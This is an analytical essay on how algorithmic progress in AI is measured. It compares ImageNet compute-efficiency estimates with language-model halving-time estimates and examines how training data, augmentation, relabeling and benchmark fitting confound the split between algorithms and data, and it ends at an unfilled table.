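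Algorithms get 65 to 71% of the credit for improvement when the training set stays the same, but only 41 to 44% when it grows. Most of this difference comes from compute rather than the extra data. BiT-L and ViT-H/14 used far more compute than ResNet-50, so compute takes a larger share of the credit. Even with data's share excluded, algorithms get only 46 to 50% of the remaining credit for these two models. Some of the added compute went into processing the extra images, which makes the effects of compute and data harder to separate.

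The later rows are more informative about data. Between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e, extra images account for 28% of the predicted improvement, almost as much as algorithms. Over the whole period, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These percentages are shares of a gain in accuracy, not of a log rate, and they count only increases in the number of images as data's contribution.

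Nearly all the credit given to algorithms comes from better use of compute, C. For ResNet-50, this accounts for 60 of the 65 percentage points, and better use of data accounts for the other 5. Ho and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for language models, where progress was mostly "data-augmenting", but the two studies count data differently. Here the data term is the number of different photographs in the training set, regardless of how often a model goes through them, so an algorithm that needs 4 passes instead of 90 saves compute but no data. Language models often train on most of their text only once, so an equally large improvement in learning speed would reduce the number of tokens and look like a saving in data.

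### Harder targets, faster progress

The halving time for reaching a fixed accuracy depends on how high that accuracy is. Erdil and Besiroglu give the halving times in this table, and the annual factors are calculated from them.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

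The last row cannot describe real progress, since research never cut the compute needed to train image classifiers by a factor of 250,000 in one year. The figure comes from the ceiling σ(D) in the formula, because a model needs σ(C) = P/σ(D) to reach accuracy P. For a model trained on ImageNet alone, the ceiling rises slowly from 85.6% in 2012 to 87.8% in 2022. A target of 60% is far below the ceiling throughout, so the rise barely changes the σ(C) needed to reach it.

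For a target of 84%, about a third of the measured progress comes from the rise in the ceiling. The target was 98.1% of the ceiling in 2012, which required a C of 3.95, and 95.7% in 2022, which required a C of only 3.10. The 2-point rise in the ceiling therefore lowered the requirement by 0.86, while the year term in C contributed 1.59 over the decade. A target of 88% was out of reach in 2012 at any amount of compute, and in 2022 it was roughly at the ceiling. When a target is that close to the ceiling, even a small rise in the ceiling can make an infinite requirement finite.

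The same difficulty arises in asking how much compute AlexNet would need to match a modern network. It also makes the fastest rates depend on the least reliable part of the fit. The slope that raises the ceiling each year is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so the ceiling may not have risen at all. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that the choice of target can change the estimated pace by a factor of ten depends entirely on the 88% row. For targets from 60% to 84%, the halving time changes only by a factor of 1.4.

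### Why nine months and not sixteen?

The paper offers two reasons for the difference from Hernandez and Brown. Its own figures don't support the first, which is that progress looks slow because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. (The paper gives this accuracy as 36.7%, which is AlexNet's error rate.) At a target of 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is 7.7 months, and the formula never gives more than about 8 months however low the target. Hernandez and Brown also found a halving time of roughly 16 months at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50.

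The other reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that this let the old networks benefit from newer libraries, such as those that speed up standard calculations on graphics chips. But faster libraries save time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so the libraries should not have affected their result. They might distort the nine-month figure instead. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed that chips ran at 30% of their peak speed when they estimated compute from training time. If better software brought later models above 30%, those models used more compute than estimated and so look more efficient than they were.

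Re-implementation can also raise an older network's score. The retrained AlexNet seems to have started from better initial values than the original, so its score included some progress made after 2012. Most of the scores in the fitted sample come from the original papers, where each network was trained with the recipe of its own time. The fit would therefore show faster progress than a comparison of retrained networks, and rightly so, but nobody has worked out how much faster.

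Excluding networks found by architecture search probably explains little. Hernandez and Brown's halving time is still 15 to 16 months without EfficientNet, which came from such a search. If anything, removing unusually efficient recent networks from a fit should make progress look slower.

A more promising explanation is that the studies measure different things. Hernandez and Brown counted compute only until a network matched AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately counted the whole training run, at the size the designers had chosen, because some methods help only at large scale. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature vision transformer, the type of network behind ViT-H/14, did badly when limited to the compute used by a digit-reading network from 1989. If many of the newer methods were like this, a comparison at AlexNet's level would miss much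 of what they contributed.

The formula cannot test this idea, because it assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale and that the pace is constant over time. Most of the sample dates from the later years, and Erdil and Besiroglu say the sample is too small to show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Part of the gap could be due to chance or to a burst of progress after 2019, when Hernandez and Brown's measurement ends.

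### The records with and without extra images

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has tracked ImageNet accuracy separately for models with and without extra training data. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* puts the best top-1 accuracy in 2022 at 91.0% with extra data and 88.5% without. The 91.0% is 27.7 points higher than the best result of a decade earlier, and models without extra data achieved 25.2 of those points. So about nine tenths of the gain needed no additional images, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that data contributed 10%. This gives the estimate some support, but only roughly, because neither of Stanford's series holds compute fixed.

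It is also unclear whether every result in the series without extra data belongs there. The record of 88.5% seems to come from *ViTAEv2* (2022), which reports reaching that score "without using extra private data". That wording doesn't rule out public data, including the full ImageNet, which has more than ten times as many images as the standard training set. On OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a ranking of published results, a model trained on the full ImageNet, MaxViT-L, has almost the same score, 88.46%. Stanford HAI's sources for the series without extra data also include *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, a study of training on Instagram photographs. The score may well come from one of that study's comparison models, which were trained only on ImageNet, but the label alone doesn't confirm this.

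Even the starting point is doubtful. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that its figures for the earliest models, including AlexNet, come from ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks. AlexNet's 63.3% comes from an ensemble of seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger release of ImageNet. A single AlexNet scores several points lower. Erdil and Besiroglu also use the ensemble's score. If they paired it with the compute of one network, their data overstate AlexNet's efficiency, which would slightly lower their estimate of progress.

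By 2021 the competition had largely moved to models trained with extra data. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) found that the best system used extra data on nine of the ten benchmarks it covered, a trend that favours companies with access to vast datasets. Byerly and colleagues reviewed the 40 highest ImageNet scores and observed that transformers had mostly needed unprecedented amounts of additional data to succeed on ImageNet. Records stalled soon afterwards, and Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports a gain of only 0.1 points in 2022. Codesota's current ranking, *ImageNet-1K*, marks the benchmark as saturated and still places first Google's CoCa, a 2022 model that Stanford HAI lists among its extra-data sources.

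### What the extra images are worth in compute

Comparing the same network with and without extra images gives a better idea of their value than comparing record scores. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists a ResNeXt-101 network that scores 79.2% when trained on ImageNet and 82.7% when trained first on Instagram photographs. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* has a similar pair from 2019, in which EfficientNet-B1 scores 79.1% without extra data and 81.5% when trained with extra images by a method called Noisy Student.

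Matching a gain of 2 or 3 points would take a great deal of compute. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a 2018 model trained only on ImageNet has an accuracy ceiling of 87.0%. Raising its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.7% would take about 60 times more compute, or about four years of algorithmic progress. An analyst who mistook the Instagram version for an ordinary ImageNet model would credit algorithms with those four years of progress. Some of the gain comes from compute, because training on the extra photographs takes many more operations. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid the crude form of this mistake by counting images, and their data term is about the right size. It implies that a thousand times more images would raise the 2018 ceiling from 87.0% to 91.1%, which would lift a score of 79.2% to about 83%. But for a model like this one, misjudging the value of the extra images by a quarter would be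 equivalent to about a year of algorithmic progress.

The obvious remedy is to fit the same formula without the extra-data models, but nobody seems to have published such a fit for training compute. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* comes closest. It marks the extra-data models in its charts, but it tracks the operations a trained model needs to classify one image. Training on extra images doesn't change that number, and the study finds that models trained this way usually form the frontier, meaning that no other model is more accurate with fewer operations. A curve drawn through the best models of each year would therefore reflect both better algorithms and more data, even on ImageNet.

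Erdil and Besiroglu have published their dataset, so someone could repeat the fit using only the models trained without extra data. More than half of the models would remain, and the formula would no longer need a slope for the number of images, which would be the same for every model. However, many of the strongest models from 2019 onwards would be excluded, and the interval around the halving time, already 4 to 25 months with the full sample, would probably widen. For now, Hernandez and Brown's 16 months seems to be the only published rate based on models that all learned from the same images.

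## How constant is the data when the training set is fixed?

ImageNet is a good control only if the training data stayed the same. The photographs did, but a network also learns from their labels, from the changes its training code makes to the images, and sometimes from another network trained on far more images. When outside information enters this way, the measured rate of algorithmic progress includes gains that came from data. The rate may also be too high because researchers who work on one benchmark for a decade can get better at that benchmark and little else. Other problems make the rate too low, since wrong labels limit the score and a good method can look useless on a dataset of this size.

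### New pictures from old ones

Nearly every ImageNet recipe alters the images during training, a practice called augmentation. Older methods crop and mirror the images. Among the newer ones, Mixup blends two images, CutMix pastes a piece of one onto another, and RandAugment applies random distortions.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the original ResNet-50 on the same photographs, but with all three of the newer augmentations, a different optimiser and a different loss function. Top-1 accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, scores only 78.3% with standard training.

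Some of this gain came from compute, because the best recipe ran for 600 epochs instead of 90. Of the paper's three recipes, the one that used the least compute is better evidence for the value of the new methods. It ran for 100 epochs on images 160 pixels across instead of 224, so it took a little over half the operations of the standard recipe, but it still reached 78.1%.

These gains used no outside photographs or labels, so they count as algorithmic under the rule OpenAI set for its efficiency records. They are harder to compare with gains in language models. When a developer has a model rewrite web pages as textbooks or as questions and answers, Millidge counts the result as better data. Yet this resembles augmentation, since both turn a fixed stock of examples into a larger and more useful one. The resemblance is incomplete, because a model that rewrites text adds things it learned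 elsewhere, while mirroring a photograph adds only the programmer's knowledge that a mirrored dog is still a dog. The rate of algorithmic progress measured on ImageNet may therefore include a kind of gain that a language-model study would attribute to data.

The gains from augmentation can be large. In *All Tokens Matter* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2021), accuracy fell by 2.0 points when the researchers dropped one augmentation that mixes pictures. The newer augmentations probably contributed little to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found, because they mostly used PyTorch's example code.

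### Labels from a network that has seen more

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows an ox, a barn and a fence. Cropping makes this worse. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Re-labeling ImageNet* that 8% of random crops miss the labelled object altogether. They used a strong classifier to produce new labels for every region of every training photograph. That classifier had been trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images.

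The new labels raised ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 78.9%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a gain of this size in 2021 is equivalent to about tripling the compute, or to a year of algorithmic progress. ResNet-50 itself trained only on the standard photographs, so a ranking based only on images would list it as having no extra data. Its training compute also excludes whatever compute Google used for the classifier that produced the labels.

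It is less clear how much of the gain came from Google's images. A weaker classifier's labels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 76.1%, so the quality of the labeller mattered. But the gain disappeared when Yun and colleagues reduced the strong classifier's output to one label per photograph. The gain depended on labels that could cover several objects and include their locations.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of outside images. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches, to label each patch as well as the whole picture. With ImageNet's original labels, it scored 82.5%. Patch labels from a network trained on ImageNet alone raised this to 83.3%, and patch labels from the network trained on JFT-300M raised it to 83.5%. So 0.8 points of the 1.0-point gain were possible without outside images. The other 0.2 points equal about four months of progress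 under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, and may be partly due to chance. When Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a hundred different random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

Even a labeller that scored only 81.6%, less than the transformer achieved without help, improved the result. Yun and colleagues' weak labeller made results worse, perhaps because its labels replaced the originals, while Jiang and colleagues kept the original label for the whole picture and added the patch labels to it. A teacher can evidently be useful even when it is less accurate than its student. In such cases the data hasn't improved in any ordinary sense, but the student's total still excludes the compute used for the teacher.

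### Image generators with a borrowed encoder

Outside data has had a much larger effect on models that generate pictures. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on ImageNet while pushing its internal signals to resemble those of DINOv2, an already trained encoder (a network that turns a picture into numbers describing its content). The generator needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match what the same design had taken 7 million steps to reach without DINOv2. If the training needed halves every 16 months, a 17.5-fold saving would look like five and a half years of progress.

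DINOv2 had learned from 142 million images. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), its developers selected them automatically for their resemblance to existing curated datasets, and the collection's quality mattered even more than its size. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the collection as closely aligned with classic computer vision tests. A fixed training set should exclude such carefully chosen data, but here it enters through the encoder.

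But much of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on those images. Yu and colleagues compared encoders using FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. Without guidance, a mid-sized generator scored 18.8 with no encoder and 9.7 with DINOv2. It scored 11.9 with either DINO or MoCo v3, older encoders that researchers usually train on ImageNet alone, so these gave about three quarters of DINOv2's improvement. This split is rough because the encoders also differ in how they learned. A bigger encoder doesn't reliably help more, either. In *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025), a version of MoCo v3 gave a score of 11.0 and PE-G, a much larger encoder, gave 12.6.

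Recent work depends heavily on such encoders. Bhanded lowered the FID of a small generator from 33.0 to 3.49 without adding training steps, and lists encoder guidance among the largest contributors. Bhanded's preferred quality measure is also based on DINOv2, so the same encoder helps both train and evaluate the model. The strongest generators in the comparison in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) also use an outside encoder in training.

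*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports training ten times faster than an earlier method that also builds on a pretrained encoder. Its method can use DINOv3 as one of its encoders. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) says DINOv3 was trained on a web collection called LVD-1689M and on public datasets, including ImageNet-1k.

Researchers can still train a generator without labels, outside images or pretrained parts. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) reports an FID of 5.89 for one such generator. However, the best (lowest) scores in its comparison come from systems built with pretrained parts, some of which were trained on images outside ImageNet.

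These results don't affect the published rates for classifiers, which cover models from 2022 and earlier. But anyone who updated those rates with recent image generators would measure the effect of DINOv2's training data along with that of the new algorithms.

### Did researchers learn the test?

Methods can become too closely fitted to a benchmark even if no outside data is used. Ege Erdil has argued that much of the progress on ImageNet is "overlearning", which doesn't carry over to tasks people care about, and that part of it would be counted as algorithmic progress in a fit like Erdil and Besiroglu's. Erdil gives the example of training a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture, which lowers its accuracy on ImageNet but improves its results on more varied tasks after further training on them. A network with higher ImageNet accuracy therefore isn't always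 more useful, but we can't tell from this example how much of the historical gain failed to carry over to other tasks.

Results from the new ResNet-50 recipes give some support to Erdil's argument. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained with the old and new recipes on five other image datasets. The recipe that added 4.3 points on ImageNet added 0.7 points on a dataset of plant and animal species, and at most 0.3 on flowers, cars and two sets of tiny images. These smaller gains may understate the recipe's benefit, because fine-tuning tends to even out differences between networks and some of the scores were already near 98%.

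In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a narrower worry. Researchers had used the same 50,000 validation images for years to choose their networks' settings, so the networks might have become fitted to those images. To check, they built a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the photo site Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had done. They chose uploads from a similar period and had paid workers check the labels under the original instructions.

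Accuracy dropped by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the later networks should have lost the most, because their designers had had longer to adapt to the old images. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues summarise the results with a straight line:

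new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. The best network led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new, so progress looks slightly faster on images that nobody could have tuned for.

Recht and colleagues suspect that the new photographs were harder than the originals. They found that accuracy depended heavily on how often workers had matched a photograph to its label. When the test used the photographs that workers chose most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. They couldn't rule out that tuning had caused about the same loss of accuracy in every network, but a constant loss wouldn't change the differences between networks.

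The line also predicts the results of the newer recipes well. It predicts that a ResNet-50 scoring 80.4% on the old images will score 69.0% on the new ones, and Wightman and colleagues measured 68.7%. Their other two recipes also came within about half a point of the line's predictions. So the new recipes made the network better at ImageNet's kind of photograph in general, not just at the test images, though they did little for other kinds of photograph.

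Millidge's argument is largely about training text that has come to resemble the tests. ImageNet's training and test photographs came from the same source from the start, so better data couldn't have raised scores by making the training set more like the test, as it may have done for language models.

Forecasters have a different reason to discount the ImageNet rate. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on when transformative AI might arrive, cut Hernandez and Brown's speed of progress in half, which turns a halving time of 16 months into 32 and an annual factor of 1.68 into 1.30. As Erdil describes it, she did this because researchers can see at once whether an idea works on ImageNet but can't test ideas directly on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Erdil agrees that some adjustment of this kind is warranted but doesn't find Cotra's very principled. The adjustment corrects for the difference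 between ImageNet and transformative AI, and doesn't imply that the ImageNet rate itself is wrong. Language-model researchers also get quick feedback from small training runs, so there is no obvious reason to apply the discount when comparing the two fields.

### What wrong labels hide

Label errors mostly make progress look slower than it is. Erdil estimates that 1 to 2% of ImageNet's labels are incorrect. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a network that recognised every photograph correctly would score only 98%. A network that scores 88% has 12 points of measured error, of which only 10 are real mistakes. If a new method halves the real mistakes, the measured error falls from 12 points to 7, a reduction of 42% rather than 50%. Halving them again takes it from 7 to 4.5, a reduction of only 36%, so equal improvements look smaller as scores approach 98%.

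Photographs with several objects make that limit less clear, because more than one label is right but only one counts. Fixing their labels also takes a lot of expert time. Yun and colleagues mention a project in which five experts took more than three months to relabel 2,000 images.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports scores on both the original validation labels and a cleaner set. A network called Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.9 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on the cleaned ones. Both networks may have nearly reached the limit of the cleaned labels too. Or Noisy Student may only have been better at guessing which of several correct answers the original labeller had picked, in which case the original labels made progress look faster than it was.

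Neither effect should matter much for the 16-month rate. Hernandez and Brown's main target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which is far below any limit set by wrong labels. Top-5 accuracy also gives a network credit for an image labeled "ox" when its first guess is "barn", as long as "ox" is among its top five guesses.

### A method that needed more pictures

A fixed training set can hide progress altogether if a new method works well only with more data. This happened with the Vision Transformer (Dosovitskiy et al.). Convolutional networks such as ResNet have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture, whereas the Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

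Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained several sizes of the Vision Transformer (ViT) on three datasets and measured top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-L has about three and a half times as many parameters as ViT-B.

| First trained on | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Gain from the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | +1.2 |
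| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | +3.0 |

When trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, Vision Transformers did worse than ResNets of comparable size, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. When pretrained on JFT-300M, they needed only a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average performance on five image datasets. For example, ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, while the largest ResNet took 3.3 × 10²¹ to reach 87.2%.

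At one halving every 16 months, a two- to fourfold saving equals 16 to 32 months of progress. But a comparison of the two designs on ImageNet-1k in 2020 would have shown no progress.

Better training recipes later recovered some of the hidden gain. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about as many parameters, training both for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k alone. With a recipe tuned for each network, DeiT-S scored 80.4% and ResNet-50 scored 79.9%. Augmentation and other training changes had apparently made up for some of the missing photographs. But when both networks used the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 scored 0.3 points higher than DeiT-S.

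### Why there may be no single split

Algorithms and data are complements if each improves performance more when combined with the other. For example, the Vision Transformer did worse than older designs when trained on a small image collection, but better when trained on a large one. In such cases, there is more than one right answer to how much progress came from data.

Let A be the factor by which a new algorithm alone cuts the compute needed for some score, D the factor by which new data alone cuts it, and B the factor for both together. If the two don't interact, B = A × D and the logarithms add up neatly. Otherwise there is something left over:

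interaction = ln B − ln A − ln D

Suppose the new algorithm alone saves a factor of 1.2, the new data alone a factor of 2, and both together a factor of 6. The natural logarithms are 0.18, 0.69 and 1.79, so the interaction accounts for 0.92, about half of the total. If the algorithm changes first, it is credited with 0.18 and the data with the remaining 1.61, or 90% of the total. If the data changes first, it is credited with only 0.69, or 39%. Averaging the two orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu's Shapley values do, gives the data 64%. This is a reasonable convention, but it adds no information beyond the two separate results.

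A fixed training set always measures ln A, the gain from new algorithms on old data. If algorithms and data are complements, ln A is the least that could be credited to algorithms, and subtracting it from the total gain credits the whole interaction to data. If they are substitutes, so that better algorithms make up for poorer data, ln A is the most that could be credited to algorithms, and the subtraction understates the contribution of data. ImageNet provides examples of both, but only experiments that vary the text and the algorithms together can show which is more common in language models.

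## What do language-model estimates measure when the text keeps changing?

The best-known estimate for language models is that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Ho and colleagues derived it from models released between 2012 and 2023. Over that period, the usual training text changed from about a million words of newspaper articles to vast collections of web pages, so their rate combines the effects of better algorithms and better text. It could even miss some algorithmic progress, because web pages are not always the best preparation for the tests they used. Later estimates rely on tests of skill instead. Most give a faster rate of progress, and better data probably contributes more to these estimates.

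### How the eight months came about

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers. They could use the 231 models for which they knew the test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate the result.

The scores are perplexities on three standard texts: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* describes WikiText as over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia articles rated Good or Featured. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 57 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 57 equally likely words. That was a good score on Penn Treebank in 2017, when AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network with 24 million parameters,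 reached 57.3, according to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*.

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The two fractions are the losses from too small a model and too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Ho and colleagues left E out of their main fit because they could not estimate it well, and found that including it hardly changed the result.

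They then added the date by assuming that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × (year − reference year))

effective D = D × e^(g_D × (year − reference year))

g_N and g_D are the log rates for parameters and data. Because training compute is about 6ND, the log rate for compute is their sum, g_N + g_D. The preprint's central estimates are 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for data, or 0.96 in total. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.6 a year and halves every 8.7 months. The median halving time over many random resamples of the data was 8.4 months.

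The preprint and conference versions of the paper give different intervals. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the conference version, they report 6.1 months for their preferred formula, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. When they pool several formulas, they get 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, which they call a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the main text. Both abstracts round the result to eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months in the preprint and 2 to 22 months in the conference version. The wider interval corresponds to a saving of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold each year.

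The central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, which Gundlach and colleagues later tried to attribute to specific inventions. But Ho and colleagues observe no gain as large as 10,000-fold between models in their sample.

The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now calls this clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. In the worst case, true progress could be nine times slower than estimated.

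### Better text or better use of text?

Suppose that a model can learn q times as much from a token of 2023 training text as from a token of 2012 text, and that a 2023 algorithm learns u times as much from any given token. The effective data from D tokens is then q × u × D. The scores depend only on this product, so a tenfold improvement in the text alone produces the same scores as a tenfold improvement in the algorithm alone. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their measured savings in compute include both kinds of improvement.

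When progress is split between parameters and data, nearly all of it falls on the data side (94% in the preprint's central estimates). In the conference version, Ho and colleagues leave parameter efficiency out of their table of contributions because it is "almost always 0%". Anson Ho finds this consistent with better data having caused most of the progress, but considers it weak evidence.

The estimated split between data and parameter efficiency gains is unstable. In resamples where the yearly gain for parameters was higher, the gain for data was lower, and either could be negative. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. In a version of the fit that counts repeated passes over the text, the central estimates are that data efficiency grows 23-fold a year while parameter efficiency shrinks by 40% a year, which is hard to believe. Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting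 procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

The sum of the yearly terms for parameters and data is more stable than either term alone, and it showed a gain in about 95% of 1,000 resamples. Larger models usually had more text as well, so different splits of the gain between the two terms can predict the scores about equally well. Even a precise split wouldn't separate better text from better algorithms, since good text might also let a smaller model reach the same score, which would look like a gain in parameter efficiency.

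### What did the models train on?

The test texts stayed the same throughout. Benchmarks such as WikiText and Penn Treebank also come with their own training text, and early models in the sample often trained only on that text. For those models, the training set was fixed, as it is in ImageNet. Later models usually trained first on a larger collection of text, which differed between developers.

Ho and colleagues say that most of the models are of the later kind, but they don't give a count, and other details in the paper suggest otherwise. Of 230 models, 127 are not transformers. These are mostly recurrent networks, which most developers had abandoned by the time training on web pages became routine. On each benchmark, most models also have a vocabulary about the size of the benchmark's own word list, typically 10,000 entries for Penn Treebank and 268,000 for WikiText-103. GPT-2, which was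 trained on web pages, instead has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces.

It seems more likely that most of the models in the sample were trained on the benchmarks' own text. If so, better data may explain less of the eight-month rate than the paper's description implies. It would still explain some of it, because the models trained on web text are also the newest and largest, and such models strongly influence the slope. The dataset is public, so it should be possible to sort the models by training text and fit each group separately.

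Text, architecture and date move together in such samples, so a statistical fit can hardly tell their effects apart. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula without the transformers, the central estimate was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. (A negative halving time means that newer models needed more compute.)

### Moving to web text could raise or lower the rate

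A model trained on web pages may do worse on these benchmarks than one trained on the benchmark's own text, which is more like the test text. Penn Treebank is an extreme case because the version researchers use has no capital letters, punctuation or numbers, as Salesforce notes, which makes it very different from ordinary web pages. WikiText is closer to normal writing, but the way its makers split words left oddities in the text, and undoing them improved one model's perplexity by about 10%.

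The formula counts every token alike, so it would predict a very good score for a model trained on billions of web tokens. If the score is only fair because the text was unsuitable, the fit can attribute the shortfall to the model's date, which makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

Adding Wikipedia to the web text has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wikipedia and other high-quality sources replaced part of a 1.3-billion-parameter model's training text, while the total amount stayed the same. Perplexity on WikiText fell 32%, from 8.27 to 5.59. By their estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change of text was equivalent to almost four years of progress. GPT-2's training text did not include Wikipedia, so its WikiText result understated the quality of its algorithms. As Wikipedia became common in training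 text over the following years, some of the resulting improvement would have looked like algorithmic progress.

This result also qualifies Steven Byrnes's view, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that better data has probably not improved perplexity. The right training text can clearly improve perplexity on a particular test, but text that is closer to Wikipedia isn't necessarily better for anything else.

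Changes in training data could therefore have made measured progress either faster or slower. They probably slowed it when developers first moved to web pages and sped it up when developers added Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues expect the overall effect to be minor because, they say, most of their models had trained on larger collections. If the sample is more evenly divided, there is less reason to expect a minor effect.

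The move to web text also changed how often models repeated their training text. The main fit counts only the size of the training set, so it treats a recurrent network that went through Penn Treebank dozens of times as if it had gone through once. In Ho and colleagues' preprint, counting every pass gave a halving time of 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9, but this meant dropping about 90 models whose number of passes was unknown. Keeping those models and assuming one pass for each gave 9.1 months. One pass is probably far too few for an old network trained on a small text, so the shorter figure may be more accurate than its wide interval suggests.

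Some of the other changes did not involve the training text. Newer models can use more of the preceding words, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the resulting yearly drop in loss was 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. They also mention that predicting pieces of words instead of whole words cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30%. Their estimated rate of progress presumably includes part of both gains. Longer contexts are a real improvement in algorithms, but the gain from switching to word pieces can partly reflect a change in how researchers measure perplexity.

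### Later rates from tests of skill

Recent estimates measure performance on exam questions, mathematics, programming and similar tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 such benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through benchmarks they each share with other models.

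To estimate algorithmic progress, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

and measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Inside a family the algorithms and data are the same and only the compute differs, which gave an average k of 0.168. Everything that compute doesn't explain goes into b. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The log rate is 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, so the compute needed falls about 6-fold each year.

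This figure depends heavily on k. It is 4 with the value from Llama 2 alone and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. The intervals for individual families run from 1 to 50. Since new families have both new algorithms and new data, b rises with improvements in either.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of average scores across ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A reader objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama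 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher guesses that the rate is 20-fold per year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its model, spending on compute can also speed up algorithmic progress, so time is not an independent cause. Anson Ho's survey of estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 gives the paper's rate as 3-fold. The survey also gives Ho's own best guess, 10-fold once all training compute is counted, which seems to be the only new estimate of 2026.

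| Estimate | Measure of performance | Annual factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
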